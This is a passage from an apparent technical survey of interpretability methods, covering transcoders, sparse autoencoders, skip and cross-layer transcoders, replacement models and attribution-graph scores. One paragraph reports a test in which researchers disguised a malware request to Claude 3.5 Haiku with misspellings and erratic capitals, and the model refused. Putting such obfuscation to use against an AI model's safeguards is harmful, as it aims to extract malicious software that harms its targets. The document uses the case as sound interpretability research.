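This split also works for the original neurons, because a dense MLP layer has the same form as a transcoder. The output direction of a neuron in an earlier layer and the input direction of a neuron in a later layer are both fixed, so their dot product is a constant. But when the neurons are polysemantic, the constant connects two units that a person can't interpret, so we learn little about concepts from it.

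SAE features are easier to interpret, but a connection between them runs through the layer's neurons and has no fixed strength (see the first section). GPT-2 small uses GELU, whose slope is almost never exactly zero, so nearly all 3,072 neurons contribute to the connection on every token.

A transcoder applies its nonlinearity to the features themselves, so a path traced backwards stops at each feature. Inactive features drop out, leaving perhaps a few dozen terms instead of thousands. Ge and colleagues write that the transcoder's advantage over the original layer is its interpretable basis, not a simpler architecture, and they attribute that basis to the sparsity constraint.

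The split describes the value that enters the nonlinearity, so it doesn't by itself determine whether a feature is active. With ReLU, the only remaining step is to check the sign, since a feature is active whenever the sum of its contributions is positive. With TopK, activity also depends on the other features, so a feature with a high sum is still inactive if enough others have higher sums, as happened to feature 3 in the example. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses TopK transcoders, so it derives the split only for the features selected on the input under study.

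### Reading the fixed weights on their own

The dot products don't depend on the text, so one could hope to read a model's circuits directly from them. Dunefsky and colleagues do this for the model's vocabulary. They take the dot product of a feature's input direction with every token's embedding and call the result the feature's de-embedding. The highest-scoring tokens are those whose embeddings directly increase the feature's activation the most. For features in the first MLP layer, where the residual stream contains little besides the embedding, these tokens are often enough to guess what a feature responds to.

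The weights between features are less reliable. A residual stream of 768 dimensions can't hold 24,576 output directions at right angles to each other, so most pairs of features have a nonzero dot product whether or not the connection is useful. Two features that are never active on the same text can have a large virtual weight between them that never affects anything. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They found that many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game led to features with no clear relation to games.

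Their correction weights each connection by how the two features behave on real text. If V is the virtual weight from feature j to feature i, the corrected value is

V · E[zᵢzⱼ] / E[zᵢ]

which is zero if the two features are never active together. With this correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. But some virtual weights close to zero also moved to the top of the list, because the features at their two ends were often active together. The corrected value therefore depends heavily on which texts the researcher averages over, and is no longer a property of the weights alone.

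Turner and colleagues tested how much interference there is by measuring each connection's effect on a model's predictions. They used a one-layer transformer without normalisation, so s plays no part, and expressed it as connections among tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. Large weights did not always indicate useful connections. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which makes sense. But a feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, and these connections either did almost nothing or made the predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. Removing the same share of connections by smallest weight did much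 more damage.

The virtual weight describes the transcoder exactly, but its size doesn't show whether the model uses the connection. Most researchers therefore start from a particular text, multiply the virtual weights by the activations on that text, and look at the largest products. This removes every connection from an inactive feature, but the resulting explanation applies only to that text.

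### The first tests against sparse autoencoders

When Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda first presented their method in April 2024, they described transcoders as an "occasionally-discussed variant of SAEs". *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, their full paper, followed in June and contained the first thorough comparison of the two. They trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which range from roughly 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and varied λ to obtain different levels of sparsity. They then compared the number of active features with the model's next-token loss when a transcoder or SAE was substituted into the model. The transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs, even though a transcoder has to compute the layer's output, while an SAE only has to compress a vector that it already has.

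To compare interpretability, they took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE with similar sparsity (44 and 48 active features per token, respectively). They then judged each feature by hand without knowing which network it came from.

| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but tied to a single token regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

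The features in the last row are also counted in the first. The sample has 41 interpretable transcoder features and 38 interpretable SAE features. That difference is too small to show that transcoder features are easier to interpret, and the sample covers only one transcoder and one SAE. The last row is more informative because single-token features are the easiest to describe and, as the random-network experiments showed, even an untrained model has plenty of them. Excluding them leaves 35 interpretable features for the transcoder and 22 for the SAE. If that gap holds for other layers and models, the transcoder's features capture more of what the model computes from context.

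### Circuits in GPT-2 small

Dunefsky and colleagues then tested whether the features help to explain a known behaviour. Given a prompt saying that a war lasted from 1737 to 17–, GPT-2 small tends to complete the second year with a number above 37. Other researchers had already traced this "greater-than" behaviour to particular attention heads and MLP layers, so Dunefsky and colleagues could compare their findings with the earlier ones. They used 100 prompts of this form and concentrated on MLP10, the second-to-last MLP layer.

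They ranked the layer's transcoder features by importance, kept the top k, set the rest to zero, and did the same with the original neurons. The score was the total probability the model gave to years after the starting year, minus the total it gave to other years. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features scored higher than the same number of neurons, so they explained more of the behaviour. Neurons do better when enough of them are kept, because all 3,072 together reproduce the layer exactly and the transcoder does not.

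One feature on the transcoder's curve, number 5315, lowered the score when the researchers included it. A sparse circuit can therefore contain features that work against the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and a researcher who looked only at the most helpful features would miss them. The experiment covered only one layer and one behaviour, in a small model that researchers had already studied closely.

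In a less guided test, the researchers started with a feature whose meaning they did not know. They traced its inputs back to earlier features and read the de-embeddings of those features, without looking at the texts that activated the original feature. From this they guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, such as a semicolon between two references in the same parentheses, and the texts that activated it most confirmed the guess. This supports the use of virtual weights, because the researchers had not seen the texts when they guessed and so could not have read a meaning into them.

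Ge and colleagues at Fudan University had independently developed transcoders for the same purpose and published their work in May 2024. They combined transcoders with SAEs on the attention layers, so that every connection between active features is linear for a given text with attention weights fixed. The contributions to a feature then add up exactly if they include the reconstruction errors, which appear in the graph as unexplained nodes.

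One example is a feature that is active inside square brackets. On a string of digits with one pair of brackets nested in another, most of its activation came from an earlier feature for the opening bracket, mainly through a single attention head. After the inner bracket had closed, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the final activation. This exceeds 100% because a closing-bracket feature reduced the activation, and measuring only the final activation would have hidden both effects.

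Ge and colleagues also revisited a task in which GPT-2 small reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave the bag to someone, and has to supply "Mary". Earlier work on attention heads had treated the sentence the same way whichever name came first, but they found that the model relied on different features depending on the order. When Mary came second, it relied on a feature for a name that follows "and", and when Mary came first, it relied instead on a feature for the likely main topic of the text. The same heads took part in both cases, so an analysis of heads alone could not have separated them. Ge and colleagues caution that their circuits describe particular inputs and may not generalise to others.

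## Why do a few active neurons lose accuracy, and how much does a linear bypass recover?

On each token, a transcoder writes along only K directions, while the MLP layer it replaces may use thousands of neurons at once. The usual explanation for the accuracy that transcoders lose is based on rank, the number of independent output directions that a linear map can produce. Writing along only K directions limits the rank, but this limit doesn't cause an error by itself. The limit also suggests a partial remedy that takes little compute, which is to add a linear path from the layer's input straight to its output.

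### The rank argument

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, set out an argument that Paulo and colleagues had earlier raised as a speculation. Let S be the set of K neurons that are active on some token. The transcoder's output is

ŷ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the neurons i in S

Apart from the fixed bias b, this is a mixture of K directions, so it lies in a K-dimensional subspace. In GPT-2 small with K = 32, that is 32 of the 768 dimensions.

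The same limit applies to the way the output responds to small changes in the input. As long as the same neurons stay active, each activation is a linear function of the input, zᵢ = eᵢ·x + βᵢ. A small change δ in the input then changes the output by Jδ, where

J = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ, summed over the neurons i in S

This matrix J is the transcoder's Jacobian. Each term in the sum has rank 1, so J has rank at most K. With K = 32, the input can move in at least 736 independent directions without changing the output, until a different set of neurons becomes active.

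The dense layer's Jacobian has the same form, but the sum runs over all H neurons, each weighted by its slope f′(eᵢ·x). In GPT-2 small, nearly all 3,072 slopes are nonzero, so the rank can be as high as 768. A ReLU layer of that size could reach full rank with only a quarter of its neurons active.

A high rank doesn't yet mean that a low-rank copy is a bad one. Suppose the inputs vary equally in every direction. The best rank-K copy of a linear map keeps its K largest singular values σᵢ, which measure how strongly the map stretches its input along each of its independent directions. The fraction of variance that the copy misses is then

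(σ²ₖ₊₁ + … + σ²₇₆₈) / (σ²₁ + … + σ²₇₆₈)

If all 768 singular values are equal, a rank-32 approximation misses 95.8% of the variance. If the i-th singular value is proportional to 1/i, it misses only 1.8%, even though the original map has full rank. The error therefore depends on how evenly the layer's effect is spread across directions.

### Does low rank force an error?

The limit on rank doesn't matter for a single input. The layer's output on one token is one vector, and one neuron whose output direction points along that vector can reproduce it exactly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) notes that as a sparse dictionary's width goes to infinity, it approaches the useless solution of one feature for every input. The limit matters in practice because dictionaries are finite, so the same few directions have to be used for every input in the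 region where they are active.

A layer of width 2 that copies its input, y = x, illustrates the trade-off. The inputs are spread evenly around the unit circle. The transcoder has H features, of which K = 1 is active for each input. Each feature's input and output directions both point at one of H evenly spaced points on the circle. The feature nearest to the input has the highest score, so it is active. If the angle between them is θ, the activation is cos θ and the squared error is sin²θ.

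| Features (H) | Fraction of variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

The layer's Jacobian has rank 2 everywhere and the transcoder's has rank 1, but a large enough dictionary still makes the error arbitrarily small. Raising K is far more efficient here than enlarging the dictionary, because with K = 2, four features pointing up, down, left and right reproduce every input exactly.

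The dictionary size needed to make up for low rank grows quickly with the number of dimensions. At K = 1, keeping the squared error at or below 25% for every input on a sphere in n dimensions requires a feature within 30 degrees of each point. This takes at least 2ⁿ features, which is more than a million for n = 20.

A larger K eases the problem considerably, because features can combine. A dictionary of 24,576 features contains about 10¹⁰⁵ different sets of 32. But a transcoder can't select freely among these sets, because each feature's score is a single dot product with the input, and its output direction is the same in every set. There would be no loss if each of the layer's outputs were a sum of at most 32 concept directions, all the directions fit in the dictionary, and the encoder could detect those concepts. Whether K = 32 is enough therefore depends on the outputs of real layers,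 and the rank argument can't settle it.

An SAE on the layer's output is also restricted to K directions per token but doesn't have to compute y, so comparing it with a transcoder helps separate the effects of these two constraints. In Pythia-160M at K = 32, Paulo and colleagues found that an SAE raised the model's loss by 1.10% and a transcoder raised it by 1.23%. The small gap suggests that most of the transcoder's increase comes from describing the output with 32 directions, and only a little from having to compute it. This is one comparison in one small model, though Oldfield and colleagues also found that predictions got worse as they lowered the rank of the experts in μMoE, a low-rank alternative to their own method.

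### "Dark matter"

Wider dictionaries have lower errors, but Gao and colleagues found that the curve for SAEs fits best with an error that levels off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark call the variance that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". They studied it in the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

For each SAE, they fitted a linear map on about 150,000 tokens to predict the error vector from the original activation. On another 97,000 tokens, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They call the part that the map predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

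In the middle layers, with K held fixed, wider SAEs had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the total variance, even across very different widths. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell slightly. Engels and colleagues infer that the linear error contains features that a wider SAE would learn, while the nonlinear error mostly contains something else.

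They tested this by training new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. A slower, more exact method of choosing the active features reduced the total error by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error can't be dismissed as harmless noise.

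Later work supports dividing the error into linear and nonlinear parts but hasn't settled what the remaining error is. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. This would fit if the linear part consists largely of features that a better-targeted SAE can learn.

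Another possibility is that some concepts don't correspond to single directions. For example, researchers had already found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied what happens when an SAE has to represent such a curved set of points, called a feature manifold. As in the circle example above, an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the manifold with more and more features. If the manifold is common in the data, this may lower the loss more than learning a rare new concept would.

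In Michaud and colleagues' model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept that has n features falls as n^−β. If β is less than α, the number of concepts found per feature tends to zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation, all the concepts were simple except for one manifold, on which the loss fell slowly as features were added. An SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts. But when the researchers trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the origin, the loss soon stopped falling and the SAEs did not devote ever more features to the manifolds. They leave open which case describes real language models.

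The usual error measure can also understate how much is missing. In many language models, a few residual-stream coordinates take enormous values, and a single direction accounts for most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, SAEs with K = 64 left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. These SAEs still did better than projecting every activation onto the best fixed 64-dimensional subspace, so choosing different directions for different tokens helps. Their dictionaries were only four times as wide as the residual stream, and they used only 5 million tokens of text, so larger SAEs might leave less unexplained.

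Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction from the SAE's input and adding it back to the reconstruction. This simple bypass reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested, so most of that error has some other cause.

These measurements all come from SAEs on the residual stream, and a transcoder's error may divide up differently. McDougall and colleagues still list finding truly nonlinear features as an open problem for their 2025 collection of SAEs and transcoders.

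### The skip transcoder

Engels and colleagues suggested adding "low-rank dense side channels" to SAEs to carry what the sparse features miss. In an SAE the channel has to be low-rank, because a full-rank one could simply copy the input to the output and leave the features with nothing to do. A transcoder's input and output are different vectors, so it can have a full-rank channel. Paulo and colleagues call the result a skip transcoder:

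ŷ = Dᵀz + b + W_skip x

W_skip is a square matrix of width O, which researchers train together with the features. It has no nonlinearity and no sparsity constraint. The Jacobian is now

J = W_skip + Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ, summed over the neurons i in S

and its rank can be as high as O. The features no longer have to reproduce the part of the layer that behaves like one linear map, and can concentrate on the rest.

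However, the bypass applies the same linear map to every token, so it lifts the rank limit only for the part of the layer that doesn't change between tokens. If we subtract the skip transcoder's Jacobians at two different inputs, W_skip cancels, and the difference has rank at most 2K. For K = 32, that limit is 64, while the same difference for a dense layer in GPT-2 small could have rank 768.

The circle example shows both cases. If the layer copies its input, setting W_skip to the identity matrix gives zero error with no features. If the layer instead returns x on the right half of the circle and −x on the left half, it is still a full-rank linear map on each half, but the two halves cancel and the best linear bypass is zero. The features must then produce the entire output, as they would without a bypass.

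The bypass adds few weights. In GPT-2 small, W_skip has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, which makes a transcoder with 24,576 features 1.6% larger. The same number of weights would be enough for only 384 extra features, so any large improvement is unlikely to come from the added size alone.

### How much accuracy the bypass recovers

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on 8 billion tokens, with K from 32 to 128, and measured how much the model's loss increased when each replaced one MLP layer. In Pythia-160M at K = 32, the loss rose by 1.10% with the SAE, 1.23% with the plain transcoder and 0.73% with the skip transcoder. The skip transcoder's linear bypass thus removed about two-fifths of the plain transcoder's loss increase, bringing it well below the SAE's.

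In Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53% and the SAE by 1.60%. The gap is larger than in Pythia-160M, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bypass, because the two also take different inputs.

In one result, a plain transcoder did worse at K = 64 than at K = 32, even though more active features should allow a closer match. This is most likely because training runs differ by chance, or because training minimises squared error while the comparison uses the model's loss. Either way, differences of a few tenths of a percent between single runs deserve some caution.

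McDougall and colleagues also report that a bypass improves accuracy in transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At the same K, transcoders with a bypass had a lower fraction of variance unexplained than those without one. This was true for both ordinary transcoders and those whose features write to several later layers.

An increase of 0.73% on a loss of about 3.2 nats is only about 0.02 nats, but late in training, a language model needs a great deal of data to lower its loss by even a small amount. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) put one skip transcoder with K = 32 into the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. The model's loss rose to that of an earlier version of the same model, trained on only 25% of the data. The comparison is rough because the earlier versions' loss did not fall steadily on the test prompts.

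### What the explanation scores cover

In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, transcoder and skip transcoder features had higher automated explanation scores on average than SAE features. Adding the bypass improved accuracy without lowering these scores.

An explanation can score well and still be far from good enough to replace the feature it describes. Paulo and Belrose tested this on their skip transcoder. They replaced its encoder with predictions from a language model, Llama 3 8B, which estimated each feature's activation from the feature's written explanation and the surrounding text. They then corrected the predictions so that each feature's activations had a realistic distribution. When they predicted all the features this way, the loss was about as high as when they set the layer's output to zero.

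The main problem was false positives. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active on each token. A judge that correctly rejected 99% of the inactive features would still switch on more than 300 by mistake, and the actual judge rejected only around 80%. An error rate of 1% would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages. The explanations therefore capture something about when a feature is active, but are far too broad to replace the computation.

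### What the bypass leaves uninterpreted

Explanation scores also don't cover W_skip, the linear bypass, because it has no features to explain. It is a dense matrix connecting every input coordinate to every output coordinate, much like the layers that transcoders are supposed to make readable. If it produces a large share of the output, even perfect explanations of the features would describe only the rest.

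Researchers can still trace circuits through the bypass. Suppose an earlier feature has output direction dⱼ and a later feature has input direction eᵢ. The bypass of a layer between them adds a connection of strength eᵢ·(W_skip dⱼ), ignoring the normalising steps. This strength is the same for every input, like the virtual weights between transcoder features. However, it doesn't explain why the layer applies this particular map or which concepts the map acts on.

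McDougall and colleagues argue that leaving this part to the bypass frees the sparse features to represent what the layer newly computes. A model may spread one concept over several layers, some of which only rotate it or pass it along, and a linear map can represent those steps directly. On a prompt that asks Gemma 3 1B to complete an acronym, they found that transcoders with a bypass needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence on the answer.

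A smaller graph is easier to read, but it may be smaller partly because the linear bypass, which doesn't appear as a feature in the graph, computes some of what the features otherwise would. To judge how much the graph explains, a reader would also need to know how much of each layer's output came through the bypass.

### The cost of binary activations

Many features are less consistent when weakly active, so the exact strength of an active feature can also carry information that its explanation leaves out. Quirke and colleagues tried to prevent this by forcing every activation to be 0 or 1. An active feature then always adds the same vector to the output, so the sparse part no longer responds to small changes in the input. In a binary skip transcoder, only the bypass can respond to them.

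On SmolLM2, a family of small open language models, the binary versions had higher reconstruction errors than the ordinary ones and raised the model's loss more. In the 135-million-parameter model, the average binary feature scored as well as or better than the average ordinary one on fuzzing. But binary training also produced features that were active on a large share of tokens, in one case more than half, and these were mostly uninterpretable. In the ordinary skip transcoder for the same layer, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens.

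When the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active, the advantage of binary activations disappeared and often reversed. The binary version did better in a single training run on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with a weighted fuzzing score of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary version. Quirke and colleagues still don't recommend binary activations for most purposes. They suspect that information once held in weak activations moved into the very frequent features, and that some polysemanticity may be impossible to remove.

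## What happens when every MLP layer is replaced at once?

A circuit usually runs through many layers, so tracing one from the prompt to the prediction requires a sparse replacement for every MLP layer. The small increases in loss in the previous section came from replacing only one layer. When researchers replace all the MLP layers at once, the errors compound, and the resulting model often predicts a different token from the original.

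### How errors compound

Let xₗ be the vector that enters MLP layer l in the original model, and let xₗ + δₗ be the vector that enters its stand-in when stand-ins have also taken the place of all earlier layers. Write Fₗ for the original layer and Tₗ for the stand-in. Leaving out attention and normalisation, the next layer receives an input that is wrong by

δₗ₊₁ = δₗ + [Tₗ(xₗ) − Fₗ(xₗ)] + [Tₗ(xₗ + δₗ) − Tₗ(xₗ)]

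The first bracket is the stand-in's error on a correct input, which training minimises. The second is the change in its output caused by the wrong input. Ordinary training never measures this change, because researchers collect the training inputs from the original model. The change can enlarge the incoming error or partly cancel it.

Suppose 17 stand-ins each make an error of length 1 on correct inputs. If the errors are at right angles to each other and the second bracket is always zero, the final error has length √17, or about 4.1. If the errors all point the same way, the final error has length 17. If each layer also enlarges the incoming error by 10%, the final error has length 40.5. Attention can increase the error further, since the heads compute their attention patterns from the distorted stream and may attend to the wrong tokens.

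In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced all 12 MLP layers of a vision transformer, and its accuracy on the CIFAR-100 test also fell, from 61.65% to 51.12%. Replacing only the last five layers did not lower its accuracy.

### Cross-layer transcoders

In their work on circuit tracing at Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a single network that covers all of them. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The features at layer m have activations

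zₘ = JumpReLU(Eₘᵀxₘ)

and the estimate of layer l's output is

ŷₗ = Σ Dₘₗᵀzₘ, summed over all layers m ≤ l

Dₘₗ is the decoder from features at layer m to the output of layer l. A feature at layer 3 of a 10-layer model therefore has eight output directions, one for each layer from 3 to 10. If we keep only the terms with m = l, we get an ordinary transcoder for each layer.

All the layers train together, on the loss

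Σₗ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖zᵢ)

The second sum runs over every feature in every layer, dᵢ is all of feature i's output directions joined into one vector, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than the L1 penalty is.

### Why the circuits get shorter

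In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Normalisation divides by this norm, so an early layer's contribution shrinks unless later layers write it again. With a separate transcoder for each layer, each repetition appears as a new feature, and a researcher has to trace the whole chain. A cross-layer transcoder can represent all the repetitions with one feature.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". The per-layer transcoders produced a path seven steps long that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT reduced these to features in layer 1. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the prediction had 2.3 links with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A shorter path is also less likely to be broken by a repeated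 feature missing from the dictionary. But a shortcut in the CLT might not exist in the original model, which may compute the answer in several steps.

We get the virtual weight between two CLT features by adding up the earlier feature's output directions for all the layers before the later feature, then taking the dot product as before.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for a model with L layers needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders, so the number of weights grows with the square of the depth. For GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer, a CLT has 12 encoders and 78 decoders. These hold 1.7 billion weights, compared with 453 million for per-layer transcoders of the same width. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU. They found that CLTs trained with the same amount of compute as per-layer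 transcoders beat them on some measures and performed about the same on others.

### The full replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's estimate gives a replacement model. At each layer, the CLT reads the residual stream, including any errors from earlier layers, and adds its estimate. The attention layers run as usual. The replacement model is a demanding test of the CLT because nothing in it corrects errors.

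Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and for a small research model with 18 layers, 17 of which have an MLP. The small model's dictionaries ranged from 300,000 to 10 million features in total across all layers, and Haiku's ranged from 300,000 to 30 million.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest CLT | 10 million | 30 million |
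| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

With the largest CLT, the 18-layer model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Agreement rose with dictionary size. It was higher with CLTs than with per-layer transcoders or with the original neurons with weak activations set to zero.

The 50% figure comes only from prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often. When two tokens are nearly tied, even a small shift in probability can change the prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the test used short texts like those the CLT was trained on, and that other measures, such as KL divergence,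 might give different results. Still, a model that predicts a different token on half of these prompts can't serve as a general substitute for the original, even though the average error in its layers' outputs is only 11.5%.

### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues therefore don't trace circuits in the full replacement model. For each prompt they build a local replacement model, in three steps:

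1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the numbers by which its normalising steps divide.
2. They substitute the CLT for the MLP layers, but hold the attention patterns and the divisors fixed at the recorded values.
3. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the original MLP output and the CLT's estimate, errₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ, as a constant.

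The local model reproduces the original's activations and predictions exactly. The first MLP layer receives the correct input, so the CLT's estimate plus the recorded error equals the correct output. The next layer then also receives the correct input, and so on through the last layer.

This agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the CLT is accurate. The outputs would match even if all the CLT's features were switched off, because the error terms would then contain the entire MLP output. The match also holds only for the prompt on which the researchers measured the errors, and only if they don't intervene on the model. When they perturbed a feature in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

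The local model is useful because everything between one feature and the next is now linear, as in the graphs of Ge and colleagues. Researchers can draw it as an attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens, and the links are the contributions of one node to another. An error node has outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards ends there without an explanation.

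Error nodes sometimes hide the whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, disguising the request with misspellings and erratic capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The CLT had probably been trained on little text of this kind.

### Scoring the graphs

Every local model matches its original perfectly, so it is more informative to measure how much of the graph runs through errors. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores, both from 0 to 1. They first take the absolute value of each link, then rescale the links so that the inputs to each node sum to 1.

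- The *completeness score* is the share of a node's input that comes from something other than an error node, averaged over nodes according to their influence on the prediction.
- The *replacement score* is the share of the total influence on the prediction that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending in an error node.

Suppose a prediction depends on a chain of three links, and at each link 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or 0.51. With five links, completeness would still be 0.8, but the replacement score would fall to 0.33. The replacement score is lower for longer paths because error can enter at each link.

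This helps explain the advantage of CLTs. In one example graph, completeness was nearly the same for the CLT (0.80) and the per-layer transcoders (0.78), but the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the per-layer transcoders. In the simple chain above, these scores would correspond to paths of about two links for the CLT and four for the per-layer transcoders. On average over a set of test prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any increase in the number of features did.

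Even a good graph is too large to read in full, so researchers prune it and count what they remove as error. For one acronym prompt, the graph had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87 after light pruning, compared with 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70 at the default setting.

Other groups have since reproduced the method. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, 2025) compared designs on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of weights. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, but the per-layer versions were "not dramatically worse". *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source training library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its CLTs explained only 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs,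 so a CLT can have a high graph score and still have a sizeable reconstruction error.

### When the measures disagree

Lower error on each layer doesn't always produce a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues found that per-layer skip transcoders, which have a linear bypass, had lower reconstruction error than plain per-layer transcoders at the same sparsity. But on GPT-2, the skip transcoders' replacement scores were no better, and usually slightly worse. On a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the bypass seemed to help, though less than a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) did.

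They suspect that the bypass passes on errors from earlier layers. This fits the rank argument, since errors in most directions don't affect a plain transcoder's output, while an error in any direction can affect the output of the bypass. The low rank that makes a transcoder less accurate on correct inputs may therefore also make it slightly less sensitive to input errors.

Another remedy is to train the replacement layers end to end, so that each learns from the inputs it will receive when all the layers are replaced. Lindsey and colleagues did this as a final stage of training, which brought the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's in KL divergence but did not raise the replacement score. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore separates reconstruction, measured by FVU and the replacement score, from replacement, measured by the KL divergence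 and top-token agreement of the whole substituted model.

End-to-end training may also make the replacement layers depend on each other's errors. In a four-layer language model, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026) found that methods trained end to end were more sensitive to a mismatch between training and testing conditions than their own method, which decomposes the model's weights. Draye and colleagues tried optimising the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. Most researchers therefore still train on reconstruction error and hope that reducing it also improves the replacement score.

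### Cross-Layer TopK

Some layers are much harder to imitate than others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. With 10 active features in every layer, the FVU was 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. A fixed number of features per layer therefore gives easy layers more than they need and hard layers too few. For Qwen, these measurements don't support Barez and colleagues' claim that middle layers are often the easiest to reconstruct.

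The method, published in November 2026, gives the whole model one budget of 360 active features per token. It scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the combined length of its output directions, then keeps the 360 features with the highest scores across all layers. For example, a two-layer model with a budget of two might have scores of 5 and 4 in the first layer and 3 and 1 in the second. A fixed allocation of one feature per layer would keep the 5 and the 3, while pooling keeps the 5 and the 4. The second layer then has no active features of its own, but the first layer's features can still write to its output.

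Zhuo and colleagues compared it with three other ways of choosing features, all with 32,768 features per layer. The graph scores are averages over 100 prompts.

| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, 10 per layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One budget per batch of tokens | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
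| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The comparison with ordinary TopK is the cleanest because the two methods differ only in whether the budget can move between layers. Letting it move lowers FVU by 0.57 percentage points and raises the replacement score by 0.04. The FVU gap to JumpReLU is larger, but JumpReLU is sensitive to the strength of its penalty, and 41% of its features had stopped activating in this run. It still had the second-highest replacement score, probably because its extra active features gave the graph more paths.

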